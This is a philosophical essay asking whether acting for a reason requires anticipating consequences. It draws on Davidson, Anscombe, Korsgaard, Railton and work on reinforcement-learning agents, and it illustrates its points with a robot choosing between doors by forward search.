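# Does acting for reasons require anticipating consequences?

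## Reasons, agency and anticipation: the question stated

Philosophers of action ask what it takes to act for a reason, as opposed to behaving in a way that an observer could find a reason for. On one influential view, an agent acts for a reason by foreseeing what an action would bring about and choosing it on that basis. Critics usually accept that this is one way to act for a reason but deny that it is the only way. People also explain what they did by saying that they had promised to do it, or that it was the honest thing to do, and neither explanation looks like a prediction.

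Ruth borrows 20 pounds from her colleague Tom and promises to pay him back on Friday. On Friday she hands him a 20-pound note. When someone asks her why, she answers, "Because I promised to."

### Actions and agents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. Acting is harder to define. The encyclopedia's *Action* begins with a graded series of cases: fire is active when it burns a log, a cat stalking a bird acts in a sense that the fire does not, and a person making a phone call or knitting a sweater does so intentionally.

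In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) identified intentional actions as those about which one can ask "Why?" as a request for a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person did not know she was doing the thing, or if her body merely jerked as she fell asleep. It does apply when the honest answer is "for no particular reason". Singh concludes in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* that, for Anscombe, whoever acts for a reason acts intentionally, but people can also act intentionally for no reason, as Ruth might when she hums while looking for her purse.

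A reason also applies to an action only under some descriptions of it. In a well-known example from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, a man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He has done one thing that can be described in several ways, and his reason for turning on the light was not a reason for alerting the prowler. Ruth's action on Friday can likewise be described as moving her hand, handing over a banknote, repaying a debt or keeping a promise.

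### Reasons for an action and the agent's own reason

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, while a motivating reason is one for which an agent in fact acts. The two can coincide or differ. *Reasons for Action*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will help to reduce obesity in children counts in its favour, and may also be the government's reason for introducing it. But if ministers act because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, their motivating reason is not the normative reason for the tax. Shakespeare's Othello has a motivating reason for killing Desdemona, her supposed infidelity, but no corresponding normative reason, because she has been faithful.

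In this usage, a goal is not a motivating reason. Othello's goal is to restore his reputation, but he acts on the considerations that Desdemona has betrayed him and that killing her would be a fitting way to restore it. Similarly, if a man goes to the barber "to get a haircut", his motivating reason is, strictly, that going there would get him one, which is a consideration about a result. Ruth's reason is that she promised, which is a consideration about something she did last week. The dispute is over whether an answer like Ruth's can be complete as it stands.

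Reasons-responsiveness is a disposition to act differently when the reasons are different. Ruth has it with respect to the loan if she would have kept her note if Tom had told her to forget the debt, or if she had already sent the money by bank transfer. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, build an account of responsibility on this idea. Roughly, an agent guides an action when it comes from her own mechanism and that mechanism is weakly responsive to reasons, meaning that there is at least one possible reason for which she would have done otherwise. How far ordinary behaviour meets even modest standards is disputed. Borg (2024), in *Acting for Reasons*, defends the common-sense view that intentional action typically responds to reasons, against experiments that seem to show that people act far more often from habit and intuition. Reasons-responsiveness is a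 pattern across possible situations, and one can establish the pattern without knowing what produces it. So it remains open whether an agent could respond to reasons without foreseeing anything.

### The desire and the belief

The standard picture of acting for a reason comes from a 1963 essay that Davidson reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On this picture, anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral convictions and passing whims, but most writers simply speak of a desire and a belief. Together, the attitude and the belief make the action intelligible, by showing what the agent saw in it, and also cause it.

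Davidson adds a causal condition to distinguish the reason someone acts for from other reasons they have for the same action. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either pair of desire and belief would make sense of the trip, yet Larry went for the haircut. Davidson explains the difference by saying that the desire for a haircut, with its belief, caused him to go and the other pair did not.

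A desire and belief can cause a movement without making it an action, as Davidson also saw. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief give him a reason to loosen his grip and cause it to loosen, but he has not acted. Philosophers have proposed many repairs, most of which require the desire or intention to guide the movement as well as start it, but none is generally accepted.

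Anscombe rejected the causal half of the picture. For her, a reason makes sense of the action from the agent's point of view and is not a separate event that precedes and produces it. But she too tied some reasons to the future. She argued that someone who does one thing so that another will happen cannot keep that intention while conceding that the other thing will not happen if they act.

On the desire-belief picture, someone who acts for a reason looks ahead in a weak sense and a strong one. The weak sense concerns the desire. Before the man flips the switch, there is no particular flipping for his desire to be about, and any of indefinitely many would satisfy it. Anyone who wants to do something she has not yet done, including Ruth, looks ahead in this way. The strong sense concerns the belief, which in the usual examples links a means to an end, such as the belief that going to Gus will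 result in a haircut. Only the strong sense involves predicting a result, and Davidson's wording does not require such a prediction, since the agent need only believe that the action has a certain property.

### What anticipation is

From here on, "anticipation" means representing, before acting, a result that an action would have, and using that representation in choosing. Foreseeing a result is not enough. Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water into a house, knowing that it is poisoned, and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. He foresees the poisoning, but by his own account the foresight plays no part in his choice. Similarly, Ruth foresees that repaying Tom will make her purse 20 pounds lighter, but she does not repay him in order to lighten it.

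Anticipating a later result differs from knowing what one is doing. Ruth can say that she is paying Tom back without watching her own hand to find out, because she knows her action under a description she would accept. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because actions take time. A woman who breaks off from a letter to cook a snack is still, in the broad sense, writing the letter, since she represents herself as writing it and uses that representation to guide what she does. Her knowledge of what she is doing therefore refers ahead to a finished letter. An important question about outcomes is whether a person's completed action should count among its own results.

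An agent also does not anticipate consequences merely because past results have shaped its behaviour. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, explains the difference using psychology's distinction between goal-directed and habitual control. In goal-directed control, a system represents the value of various outcomes and which actions lead to them, and uses these to calculate what to do. In habitual control, the system has learned values for the actions themselves. It favours actions that tended to turn out well in a given situation, without representing the good outcome when it acts. Suppose that Ruth's parents praised her every time she returned a borrowed toy, and that she now gives things back without a thought. The praise explains her habit, but it does not follow that she expects praise, or anything else, on Friday.

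### Narrow and wide outcomes

A narrow outcome is an event or state that an action causes and that is distinct from the action. Ruth could foresee several: Tom will have 20 pounds more and she will have 20 pounds less, Tom will be pleased and may lend to her again, and her unease about owing money will stop.

A wide outcome is one whose description includes the performance of the action, and sometimes its motive. Ruth could foresee that she will have repaid her debt, that she will have kept her promise, or even that she will have kept it because it was a promise. Given that she borrowed and promised, handing over the money *is* repaying the debt and keeping the promise, and does not cause these as further events.

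A single ordinary verb can fall on both sides of the distinction. Davidson remarks in a footnote that people often define actions partly by a final stage or consequence. "Repay" is such a verb, so if the note blows into the river before it reaches Tom, Ruth has not repaid him. Tom's having the money is thus a narrow outcome of Ruth's hand movement, but the movement can be described as a repayment only if he gets the money.

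Which of these considerations, if any, is Ruth's reason? One way to find out is to imagine removing them one at a time and see whether she would still act. Defenders of a non-causal view of reasons use such a test on a woman called Mary, who eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it had it been tasteless, but not had it been bad for her, then she ate it for her health. Suppose that Tom is about to emigrate and will never lend to Ruth again, that he has forgotten the loan, and that he is too rich to notice 20 pounds. If Ruth would still pay him, but would have kept the money had she never borrowed or promised anything, it is hard to maintain that she acts for the sake of his goodwill or his finances.

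Another woman might say the same words but fail the test, because she means to ask Tom for 200 pounds next month and would not pay if he were emigrating. Her reason is a narrow outcome, whatever she tells people. The test can also mislead if Ruth cares enough about both the promise and the prospect of another loan that either alone would make her pay. She would still pay if one were removed, so the test would suggest that neither was her reason.

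One narrow outcome is harder to dismiss. Ruth would not hold out the note if she thought the wind would take it, so she does represent the money's reaching Tom, and she uses that representation at least in choosing *how* to pay. This is enough for a philosopher who thinks that acting for a reason always involves some anticipation, but one who thinks that the reason itself must always be an expected result needs more. Ruth does not give the money's reaching Tom as her reason for paying, and if she is the first Ruth, her answer is sincere. The second philosopher therefore has to look among the wide outcomes and propose that she pays because she will then have kept her promise. The critic replies that her reason is the promise, which lies in the past.

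### Enough for reasons, or required for them

A condition is sufficient for something if meeting it is enough, and necessary if nothing qualifies without meeting it. A bank transfer would be sufficient for repaying Tom, but it is not necessary, since he could be repaid in cash.

The sufficiency claim is that choosing by anticipation is enough for acting for reasons. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) defends a claim of this kind about artificial systems that learn from reward. Butlin argues that these systems are capable of something that may reasonably be called action for reasons if they perform forward search, which means using a model of the environment to compute where each available action would lead. One can accept this and still think that Ruth acts for a reason in some other way. Dung also requires beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons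 and endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether an agent could do without these.

The necessity claim is that acting for reasons requires anticipating consequences. A broader claim is that every kind of agency requires it. The necessity claim can mean either that an agent must anticipate consequences each time it acts for a reason, or only that it must be able to anticipate them.

| Version | What it asserts | What would refute it |
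|---|---|---|
| Agency version | Every agent is able to anticipate | An agent of any kind that cannot anticipate |
| Single-action version | Every action done for a reason involves anticipation | One action done for a reason without anticipation |
| Capacity version | Every agent that acts for reasons is able to anticipate | An agent that acts for reasons and cannot anticipate |

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defends the agency version, identifying the essential property of agency as the ability to make counterfactual models of what would happen if one acted in various ways. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, attribute a minimal agency to bacteria, which regulate their exchanges with their surroundings to stay alive and need not represent any goal in doing so. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, says more generally that philosophers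 who start from human intentional action struggle to give a positive account of simpler forms. If bacteria are agents and cannot anticipate, the agency version is false, but the other two versions are unaffected, because bacteria could be agents without acting for reasons.

The single-action version faces different possible counterexamples. A driver changes gear, or a jazz musician responds to a phrase, with no apparent thought of what will follow. If one such action is done for a reason and without anticipation, the single-action version is false. The capacity version could still be true, because drivers and musicians can foresee results at other times. Its defenders can add that skilled and habitual actions usually serve longer-term goals, such as getting home, which the person set by thinking ahead. But they still need to explain why an ability that a person isn't using on a given occasion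 should matter to whether the person acts for a reason then.

A counterexample to the capacity version would also refute the other two. It would be an agent that acts for reasons but cannot anticipate at all. Its actions would be done for reasons without anticipation, which would refute the single-action version, and its being an agent would refute the agency version. Ruth can anticipate, since she is an adult who plans her week. So even if she pays Tom with no result in mind, her case can count only against the single-action version.

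## The case that anticipation is sufficient

Larry clearly acts on an expected result when he goes to Gus for a haircut, whatever Ruth's reason for paying Tom may be. The sufficiency claim is that anyone or anything that chooses in this way acts for a reason. Butlin defends the claim for artificial systems. Engineers have written out the steps by which these systems choose, so we can check what a system represents when it chooses.

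### Choosing by forward search

Imagine a robot with a low battery in a corridor that has a door on the left and a door on the right. Room A contains a charger, room C contains a faster one, and room B is empty. Sliding partitions behind the doors keep moving, so neither door always leads to the same room. The robot performs forward search if, before it moves, it works out for each door which rooms it might reach and how good it would be to be there. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from a numerical reward, the calculation looks like this:

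Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) × [R + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current state (being in the corridor), a is an action open to the robot, and s′ is a state that might come next. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that s′ will follow if the robot does a in s. Together, these probabilities make up the transition function, and the robot's stored estimate of them is its model of the environment. R is the reward for the step itself. V(s′) is the value of the next state, meaning the total reward the robot can expect from there on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and the lower it is, the less later rewards count. Σ means that the robot does the multiplication for every possible next state and adds up the results. The sum, Q(s,a), is the total reward it can expect from doing a in s.

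Suppose that going through a door brings no reward (R = 0) and that later rewards count in full (γ = 1). Rooms A, B and C have values of 10, 0 and 12, respectively. The left door leads to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2, while the right door leads to B or C with probability 0.5 each.

- Left: 0.8 × (0 + 10) + 0.2 × (0 + 0) = 8
- Right: 0.5 × (0 + 0) + 0.5 × (0 + 12) = 6

So the robot goes left, even though the best room is on the right. If it learns that the charger in A has weakened and lowers that room's value to 7, left scores only 5.6 and the robot goes right, without first having to try the left door again and get less reward than it expected. It would also switch if the chance of reaching A fell below 0.6, or if the left door were so heavy that pushing it open reduced the reward by 3 units.

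The values of the rooms can come from looking further ahead. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of the expected states after each action and another of the expected rewards in each state. It fills in the tables by exploring. Then it calculates the total expected reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first step of the best one. A simpler robot might go left only because training had given that action a stored score of 8, called a cached action value. It would make the same move without representing room A.

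### From the calculation to a reason

Dung reports Butlin's argument that systems that search forward act for reasons. These systems represent which states would follow from their actions and how valuable those states are, and they choose on that basis. They therefore act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals", and acting on such facts is acting for reasons.

The robot's reason is the fact that going left would probably lead to room A. Like Larry's reason, it concerns a result. The value of 10 serves as the goal and is not itself the reason. The 0.2 chance of ending up in the empty room counts against going left, and the score of 8 takes both possibilities into account. The score is not an additional reason, just as "on balance I should go" is not a further reason for going.

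The robot can also be wrong. If someone bricked up room A last night, the robot will still go left, acting on a consideration that no longer holds. It is then in Othello's position, with a motivating reason but no corresponding normative reason.

Forward search also makes it easier to tell an agent's own reason from others that would justify the same action, as with Larry's haircut and his cream soda. If room A is also the safest place in a fire, that is a good reason to go there, but it is not the robot's reason if fire safety appears nowhere in its model or values. Davidson required that an agent's reason help cause the action, and in forward search we can trace which representations did.

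Some philosophers will find the phrase "given their goals" too permissive. In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó (2023) criticise a notion of rationality on which any behaviour is rational if it efficiently serves a given goal. They point out that one could assess a digestive system by that standard, and that an addict would count as rational for maximising his intake of a drug. Butlin's argument doesn't extend to digestion, since a stomach does not represent outcomes and choose between them. It does extend to the addict, which seems right. If he crosses town because his dealer is there, he acts for a reason, whether or not it is a good one. It is harder to say what makes room A's value a goal of the robot's rather than just a number someone typed in.

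### Dung's objection

Dung replies that Butlin has described only goal-directed control. In Dung's account, agency has five dimensions, and goal-directed control belongs to the first.

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Whether a system seeks out some states and avoids others and, at a high level, whether it calculates the value of outcomes |
| Autonomy | Whether it starts its own activity, and how far it relies on learning instead of built-in knowledge |
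| Efficacy | Whether it can affect the world without someone else's help |
| Planning | How far ahead it can make decisions that depend on one another |
| Intentionality | Whether it can act for reasons |

A system needs some goal-directedness to score above zero on the other dimensions, but otherwise it can score high on one dimension and low on another. The robot could therefore be strongly goal-directed without acting for reasons.

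This classification can't refute Butlin by itself, because a single ability might count towards two dimensions. Dung's better argument concerns the unconscious control of movement. When a woman reaches for a cup, her brain may predict where various motor commands would take her hand and select the command with the best expected result. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) analyses computational models of motor control in which a policy selects actions to maximise expected future reward, using a predictive model of the world. If her brain works like that, it selects commands by representing where each would lead and how good the result would be. But she has no access to these calculations and cannot reflect on them, so it would be odd to say that she had a reason for each tiny correction of her wrist.

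Melis and Monsó describe the same contrast in someone catching a ball. At the personal level, the explanation for why she catches it is that she wants to and thinks the ball is in a certain place. At the sub-personal level, nerves and tissue explain each small adjustment of her muscles, and the same adjustments would occur if she were only pretending to catch something. Dung concludes that a reason must be, or be represented by, one of the agent's own mental states, which Dung calls a belief.

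Dung uses an account of belief from the philosophers Newen and Starzak that does not presuppose a human mind. On their view, a creature has beliefs only if its information is separate enough from its motivation to combine with different motives and with other information. The information must also have some internal structure, typically elements that stand for objects or properties, and the creature must sort new information and revise what it holds in response to new evidence. A forward-searching robot meets part of this condition by design, because it stores where the doors lead separately from how good the rooms are. That is why it could respond at once when the charger weakened. A robot that revises its tables as it explores also responds to new evidence. But a table that only numbers the states may not have enough structure, since nothing in "state 3" stands for a charger or a room.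 Dung thinks it conceivable that some existing or near-future systems of this kind satisfy the whole condition. It is much less clear that they could reflect on their reasons and endorse or revise them, which Dung also requires.

### Reasons represented as reasons

The demand for reflection owes much to the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard. *The Activity of Reason* (Korsgaard 2009) describes the ground of an action as a representation that causes an animal to do what it does. An animal perceives its surroundings as calling for responses, with food as something to be eaten and a predator as something to be avoided. Human beings are also aware that they perceive things in a certain way and that the perception inclines them to act. Someone who notices that the sight of a cake is drawing her across the room can ask whether to go along with it. Korsgaard calls this gap between inclination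 and action "reflective distance". Before the woman can act, she has to endorse the ground or refuse to. A reason, on this view, is a ground that the agent has endorsed.

Korsgaard (2008), in *Acting for a Reason*, describes the same condition as a feature of motivation. Someone who acts for a reason responds to a consideration and is conscious that her response is appropriate to it. She chooses the act together with the end she does it for, so her choice expresses approval of her own motive.

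The robot fits neither Korsgaard's description of other animals nor her description of human beings. Korsgaard believes that perception and desire are not strictly separate in other animals, whereas the robot keeps its map apart from its values. But unlike a human being, it never considers whether the prospect of reaching room A ought to move it. Searching further ahead would not change this, because the robot would be considering more rooms, not its own motivation. So the fact that left probably leads to A is at most the ground of the robot's action, and by Korsgaard's standard it is not a reason.

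Korsgaard explains well why a creature that can step back from its inclinations needs reasons. It doesn't follow that a creature unable to step back has none, unless one already accepts that reasons are endorsed grounds. She also says that people's reasons, or at least their initial ones, are what would have caused their actions if self-consciousness had not intervened. A dog and a woman might then cross the room because of the same cake. The woman has approved of her motive and the dog has not, but one can describe this as a difference between two ways of acting for a reason.

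In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill gives a separate argument for distinguishing reflective from unreflective action. Someone sees that the last bus is about to leave and runs. She may be running to reach the bus in time, or so that the driver will see her and wait. She may not be aware of either as her reason, although her running has a purpose and makes good sense. Butterfill reserves "done for reasons" for actions that happen partly because the agent is aware of the reasons for them. Butterfill argues that people care about their reasons even for very simple actions, and that this concern would make no difference to what they do if there were only one kind of purposive action.

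The argument is not very persuasive, since being aware of a reason could help people explain and correct what they do without being necessary for acting on that reason. The bus case also differs importantly from forward search, because the runner may represent no particular connection between running and getting on the bus, while the robot represents the connection between the left door and room A.

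### Animals and small children

If acting for a reason requires reflection, then many creatures that seem to act for reasons do not. A two-year-old pushes a chair to the counter because she can reach the biscuits from it. She has probably never considered whether this is a good reason for moving a chair, and she may not be able to. Butterfill accepts this consequence and writes that infants, dogs and rats respond to reasons, "but never knowingly". Others conclude that the requirement is too strong. The child acts on a fact about what the chair would let her do, and assessing that fact as a reason looks like a further skill she will learn later.

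Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that animals can act for reasons of their own without having concepts of those reasons. An animal that salivates where its food usually arrives will do so even if an experimenter withholds the food whenever it salivates, because the response does not depend on what salivating leads to. An intentional agent is more flexible. It can try several means to one end, make mistakes and try again, and what it does depends on how its ends combine with what it perceives. Hurley thinks this flexibility is enough to make a reason the animal's own, even if the animal can reason this way only in a few settings, such as dealing with its companions.

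Hurley also does not think an agent must be conscious of its reasons. People who deceive themselves can act for reasons they are not conscious of, and those reasons are still theirs. Hurley asks why anyone should expect more of animals.

One can draw on Hurley to answer the objection about motor control without making reflection a requirement for acting for reasons. The woman's brain uses its predictions about her wrist to guide the reach, but she can't use them to decide whether she wants coffee or whether to leave the cup for a guest. By contrast, the robot as a whole uses its estimate of where the left door leads to make a decision, and it could use the same estimate if it later needed room A for something else. Perhaps a represented fact belongs to an agent when the agent can use it to pursue its various ends. The robot would then act for a reason, and the woman would have no reason for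 any individual adjustment of her wrist.

However, this answer weakens the sufficiency claim, because forward search would be enough only when it guides the agent as a whole, not whenever it occurs somewhere inside the agent. Hurley would go further, holding that rationality depends on what a creature can do and that very different internal mechanisms can support it. On that view, finding the right algorithm in the robot's program isn't enough to establish that the robot acts for reasons.

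A defender of the reflection requirement could instead deny that it excludes all animals. Melis and Monsó distinguish unreflective from reflective responses to evidence. A gazelle at a waterhole hears a rustle and stops believing that it is safe to drink. Its response is unreflective because it treats the rustle as a reason to change its belief without representing it as a reason. Melis and Monsó look for signs of reflection in cases where an animal learns that a source of information is unreliable. This gives the animal grounds for dropping a belief but not for believing the opposite, and they argue that responding to it requires thinking about the evidence itself.

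In one cited experiment, a person pointed dogs to whichever of two containers held food. The person then sometimes pointed to the empty container, before becoming reliable again. The dogs tended to stop following that person's pointing, but they followed a newcomer's. In another study, chimpanzees chose between two grapes behind lenses that made the larger one look smaller, and learned to pick the one that looked smaller.

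Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, are sympathetic to the idea but deny that these results support it. The dogs had repeatedly found nothing where the person pointed, so they may have stopped associating that person's pointing with food. The chimpanzees could have learned a rule about which grape to pick without thinking that the other one only *seemed* big. In both studies the animals learned through repeated disappointment, which could produce the same behaviour with or without reflection. Niederl and Virányi suggest testing whether animals can learn from others that a source is unreliable, without being let down by it themselves. Until animals pass such tests, someone who requires reflection has little evidence that any animal meets the requirement. Even if some animals do, the two-year-old with the chair would also need to meet it.

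### Learning and minimal agency

Dropping the reflection requirement does not explain how the robot comes to have goals. Butlin addresses this in the 2022 paper on minimal agency, the most basic difference between agents and everything else. Agents can succeed or fail. A glacier can reshape a valley, but it can't do so correctly or incorrectly. A heart can do its job well or badly, but it has only a function and is not an agent. Butlin argues that having a goal depends on a particular kind of history.

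Butlin's account requires an agent to have learned to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a similar condition, which a bird meets when it learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. Butlin adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. The learning must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to increase a certain kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

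The image classifier AlexNet satisfies Dretske's condition but not Butlin's. During training it receives a picture, gives an answer and then receives the correct label. Its answer has no effect on which picture comes next, so it cannot learn to give an answer for the sake of what will follow. By contrast, a system that learns to play video games can learn to make a move that earns no points but leads to a part of the game where many are available, because training gives the move some of the credit for those later points. The game-player that Butlin describes does this with cached action values and no forward search. If it is an agent, the agency version of the necessity claim is false.

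Butlin also denies minimal agency to several systems that might seem to have it:

- A planner that relies entirely on a model supplied by its programmers has not learned how its actions lead to results.
- A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best does learn, but its choices never change the situation it faces next.
- A language model trained only to predict the next word produces outputs that have no effect on its later training inputs. Developers were already giving some language models further training by reinforcement learning when Butlin wrote, and this verdict does not cover them.

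The case of the planner matters for the robot in the corridor. If engineers typed in all the robot's probabilities and values, it still performs the calculation set out above, but on Butlin's account it is not an agent and so presumably does not act for reasons. If it learned by exploring and receiving rewards, it is an agent. The sufficiency claim must therefore be limited to systems with the right sort of history, which fits Butlin's own argument because that argument concerns systems that learn from reward.

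Butlin accepts that two robots could make the same calculation, with the same numbers, and only one of them be an agent, which may seem strange. Butlin also accepts that an exact replica of a human adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first, whereas a trained system that can no longer learn remains an agent. The alternative is to judge agency only by the reasoning just before an output, but then it is hard to distinguish AlexNet from the game-player, because neither does much reasoning at that stage.

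The robot's values can count as goals because of its history. It behaves as it does because such behaviour has tended to bring more reward, and the goal belongs to the whole robot because the whole robot interacts with its surroundings. This suggests another reply to Dung, which is that the part of the brain that controls a reach has a function, like the heart, but no goals and therefore no reasons. But motor control also improves through feedback, and each command changes what the brain senses next. Butlin would have to explain why that part of the brain is not itself an agent.

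## The case that anticipation is necessary

Even if the robot in the corridor goes left for a reason, something that never looks ahead might act for reasons too. Several philosophers and psychologists give grounds for doubting this. Some think looking ahead is what makes something an agent, and others think an agent without foresight could not respond reliably to its reasons. They can all point to a great deal that anticipation explains, but the necessity claim is stronger because it rules out acting for reasons without it.

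### Anticipation as the essence of agency

Majid Davoody Beni's *Agency as a functional kind* makes the necessity claim about agency, treating the ability to make counterfactual models of one's actions as essential to it. The robot uses such a model when it works out what it would find behind the right door and then goes left. The definition is meant to cover both natural and artificial agents, since membership in a functional kind depends on what something can do, not what it is made of.

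Davoody Beni also calls this property "super-explanatory". Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau (2020), in *Essential Properties Are Super-Explanatory*, use the term for a core property that explains why members of a kind have so much in common. For example, silver's atomic structure explains why pieces of silver conduct electricity very well, melt at about 962°C and tarnish in similar ways. Godman and colleagues argue that such a property is essential to its kind, so a metal with a different atomic structure would not be silver, even if it looked like silver.

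Agents also share several features: they choose between options, try another means when one fails, and change course when circumstances change. An ability to model outcomes would explain all of these. If that ability is the super-explanatory property of agency, nothing without it could be an agent, even if it behaved like one. The capacity version would then also be true, though the single-action version might not be.

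The definition has the advantage of excluding things that merely keep themselves stable. A pendulum returns to rest after a push, but it doesn't represent what would happen if it moved differently.

However, the comparison with silver is of limited help, because chemists could start from samples that everyone accepted as silver, whereas philosophers disagree about which things are agents. If we start from people, rats and planning robots, an ability to model outcomes may well explain the features they share. If we add bacteria, or Butlin's game-player, which learns good moves without modelling where they lead, we need a different explanation. Godman and colleagues also claim only that kinds typically involve super-explanatory properties, so agency might be an exception.

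The argument is also difficult to apply to a functional kind, because its members can work by different mechanisms. A spring explains much of how a wind-up clock works, but a quartz clock has no such spring and is still a clock because it tells the time. Similarly, something that could choose well and correct its mistakes without modelling outcomes would seem to do what agents do. Davoody Beni could reply that modelling outcomes is the function that defines agency, not just one mechanism for performing it. But that reply would need an argument to persuade a critic who thinks that agents are defined by how they act.

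### Railton's affective account

The American philosopher Peter Railton asks more specifically how people manage to act for reasons. Hochstetter and Wong (2017), in *Affective Control of Action*, set out four problems that Railton thinks any answer must solve:

- **Deviant causal chains.** What is missing when a reason causes a movement but not an action, as it does when Davidson's climber loses his grip?
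- **Regress.** To act for a reason, Ruth must guide what she does by that reason. If guiding is itself something she does for a reason, she must also guide the guiding, and so on without end.
- **Attunement without deliberation.** People often respond to reasons that they have not stopped to think about. How do they do it?
- **Rationalization.** Unconscious states can guide people's behaviour, and people often make up an explanation afterwards. What distinguishes the real reason from the invented one?

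Railton believes that the affective system solves all four. This group of brain structures, which includes the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, processes emotion and reward. *The affective dog and its rational tale* (Railton, 2014) draws on research that describes it as a flexible learning system, although psychologists have often seen it as a source of fast, automatic reactions. In Railton's 2017 account, the system evaluates situations, possible actions and their outcomes, and deliberate reasoning builds on these evaluations.

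In *Emotion meets action*, Hommel, Moors and colleagues explain Railton's proposal as a control loop. A simple loop starts an action when it detects a discrepancy between how things are and how the agent intends them to be. A more efficient loop uses a predictive model to detect probable discrepancies in advance, so the agent can prevent them. Emotions signal that something needs to be done and allow very different goods and dangers to be compared on a common scale.

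Suppose Ruth is about to tease a colleague at a party. She notices that his eyes are red, feels uneasy and says something kind instead. On an account like Railton's, her unease comes from a prediction of how he would take the joke. This explains how she can respond to a reason without deliberating. It also stops the regress, because feeling uneasy is not another thing she does for a reason. If she later says she held back because it was getting late, we can call this a rationalization, since the time played no part in the evaluation that guided her.

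The climber is a harder case because an emotion loosens his grip. Railton needs to distinguish an emotion that guides a movement by evaluating it from one that merely makes a hand shake.

Eder (2017) finds a similar solution to the regress in the work of the psychologist Richard Ridderinkhof. According to ideomotor theory, thinking of a movement's effect tends to set off the movement. Ridderinkhof adds that people evaluate the anticipated effect before they move, and that this evaluation influences the impulse to move. Eder points out that this explanation requires neither a separate act of will nor a little person inside the head who considers what to do.

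If every response to a reason involves such a forecast, Railton's account supports the single-action version, at least for human beings. But the affective system is supposed to evaluate actions as well as outcomes. Ruth might feel uneasy about telling a lie because it would be a lie, without predicting its consequences. The affective system would then explain how she can act for a reason without anticipation.

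Hochstetter and Wong also argue that Railton's problems presuppose a causal theory of action like Davidson's. Philosophers who see action as the exercise of an agent's capacities will reject at least the deviance and regress problems, and followers of Anscombe will probably reject all four. Hochstetter and Wong suggest starting instead from how an agent guides or controls an action, which makes the affective system look like one source of control among many. They also think solving Railton's problems requires the motor system, which plans and carries out bodily movements, and ask why only the affective system should use internal models.

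They also deny that emotions influence behaviour only through evaluations. When a frightened person freezes, her muscles stiffen and her heart slows, while her attention sharpens and prepares her to respond. Blakemore and Vuilleumier (2017) agree that several systems and mechanisms are involved. They note that direct connections from the amygdala to other parts of the brain can produce freezing or a stronger startle without a separate, prior motivational state.

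Not all of these criticisms count against the necessity claim. If the motor system also uses predictive models, people anticipate in more ways than Railton described. Freezing would be a counterexample only if people froze for a reason, and usually they don't. The more serious problem is that Railton's solution to his four problems, even if complete, might not be the only one. In *Every action is an emotional action*, Bence Nanay credits Railton with showing that emotions are deeply intertwined with acting for a reason and help people to do it, but people might also be able to act for a reason in other ways.

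Wu's *Attunement and Reason* offers a rival account of attunement as a readiness to attend to reasons. Wu argues that people must attend to reasons to act on them, but attending to a reason need not be predicting a result. Ruth, for example, can attend to the fact that she made a promise, which is a past event.

### Expectation, error and learning

Railton returned to agency in a working paper with the computer scientist Joyce Chai, *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, updated July 2026). The paper lists seven capacities that agents have to different extents. The robot in the corridor can illustrate all of them.

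| Capacity | In the robot |
|---|---|
| Representation | It registers the corridor, its low battery and the two doors |
| Goal-directedness | It values rooms with chargers and uses its resources to reach them |
| Expectation | It gives the left door a score of 8 and the right door a score of 6 |
| Decision-making | It selects the left door and starts moving |
| Planning and self-monitoring | It works out a series of moves and checks its progress |
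| Learning | It revises its estimates when things turn out differently |
| Autonomy | It does all this without an operator |

Chai and Railton also call agency a functional kind, but in a different sense from Davoody Beni. They mean that the seven capacities together let a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances, and they do not single out one essential property.

Expectation is especially important because a system that expects nothing cannot find out that it was wrong. Chai and Railton write that agency involves acting on expectations, so every exercise of agency is also an experiment. An earlier paper, *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past* (Seligman, Railton and colleagues, 2013), describes the resulting form of learning as a cycle in which the learner has an expectation, observes what happens, detects any discrepancy, changes the expectation to reduce it,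 and starts again.

Suppose the robot has taken the left door ten times and reached room A on eight of those trips, so it estimates a 0.8 chance that the door leads there. On the next trip it ends up in the empty room B. Its estimate falls to 8/11, or about 0.73, and its score for going left falls from 8 to about 7.3. After four such failures in a row, the estimate is 8/14 and the score is about 5.7. The right door still scores 6, so the robot now goes right.

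Seligman and colleagues add that a learner must start with some bias, expecting the future to resemble the past to some extent. A robot that starts out considering every possible sequence of results equally likely can't learn from experience. After reaching room A nine times in a row, it will still think a tenth arrival no more likely than a failure, because it initially considered ten arrivals exactly as likely as nine arrivals followed by a failure. As a learner gains experience, its initial bias usually matters less.

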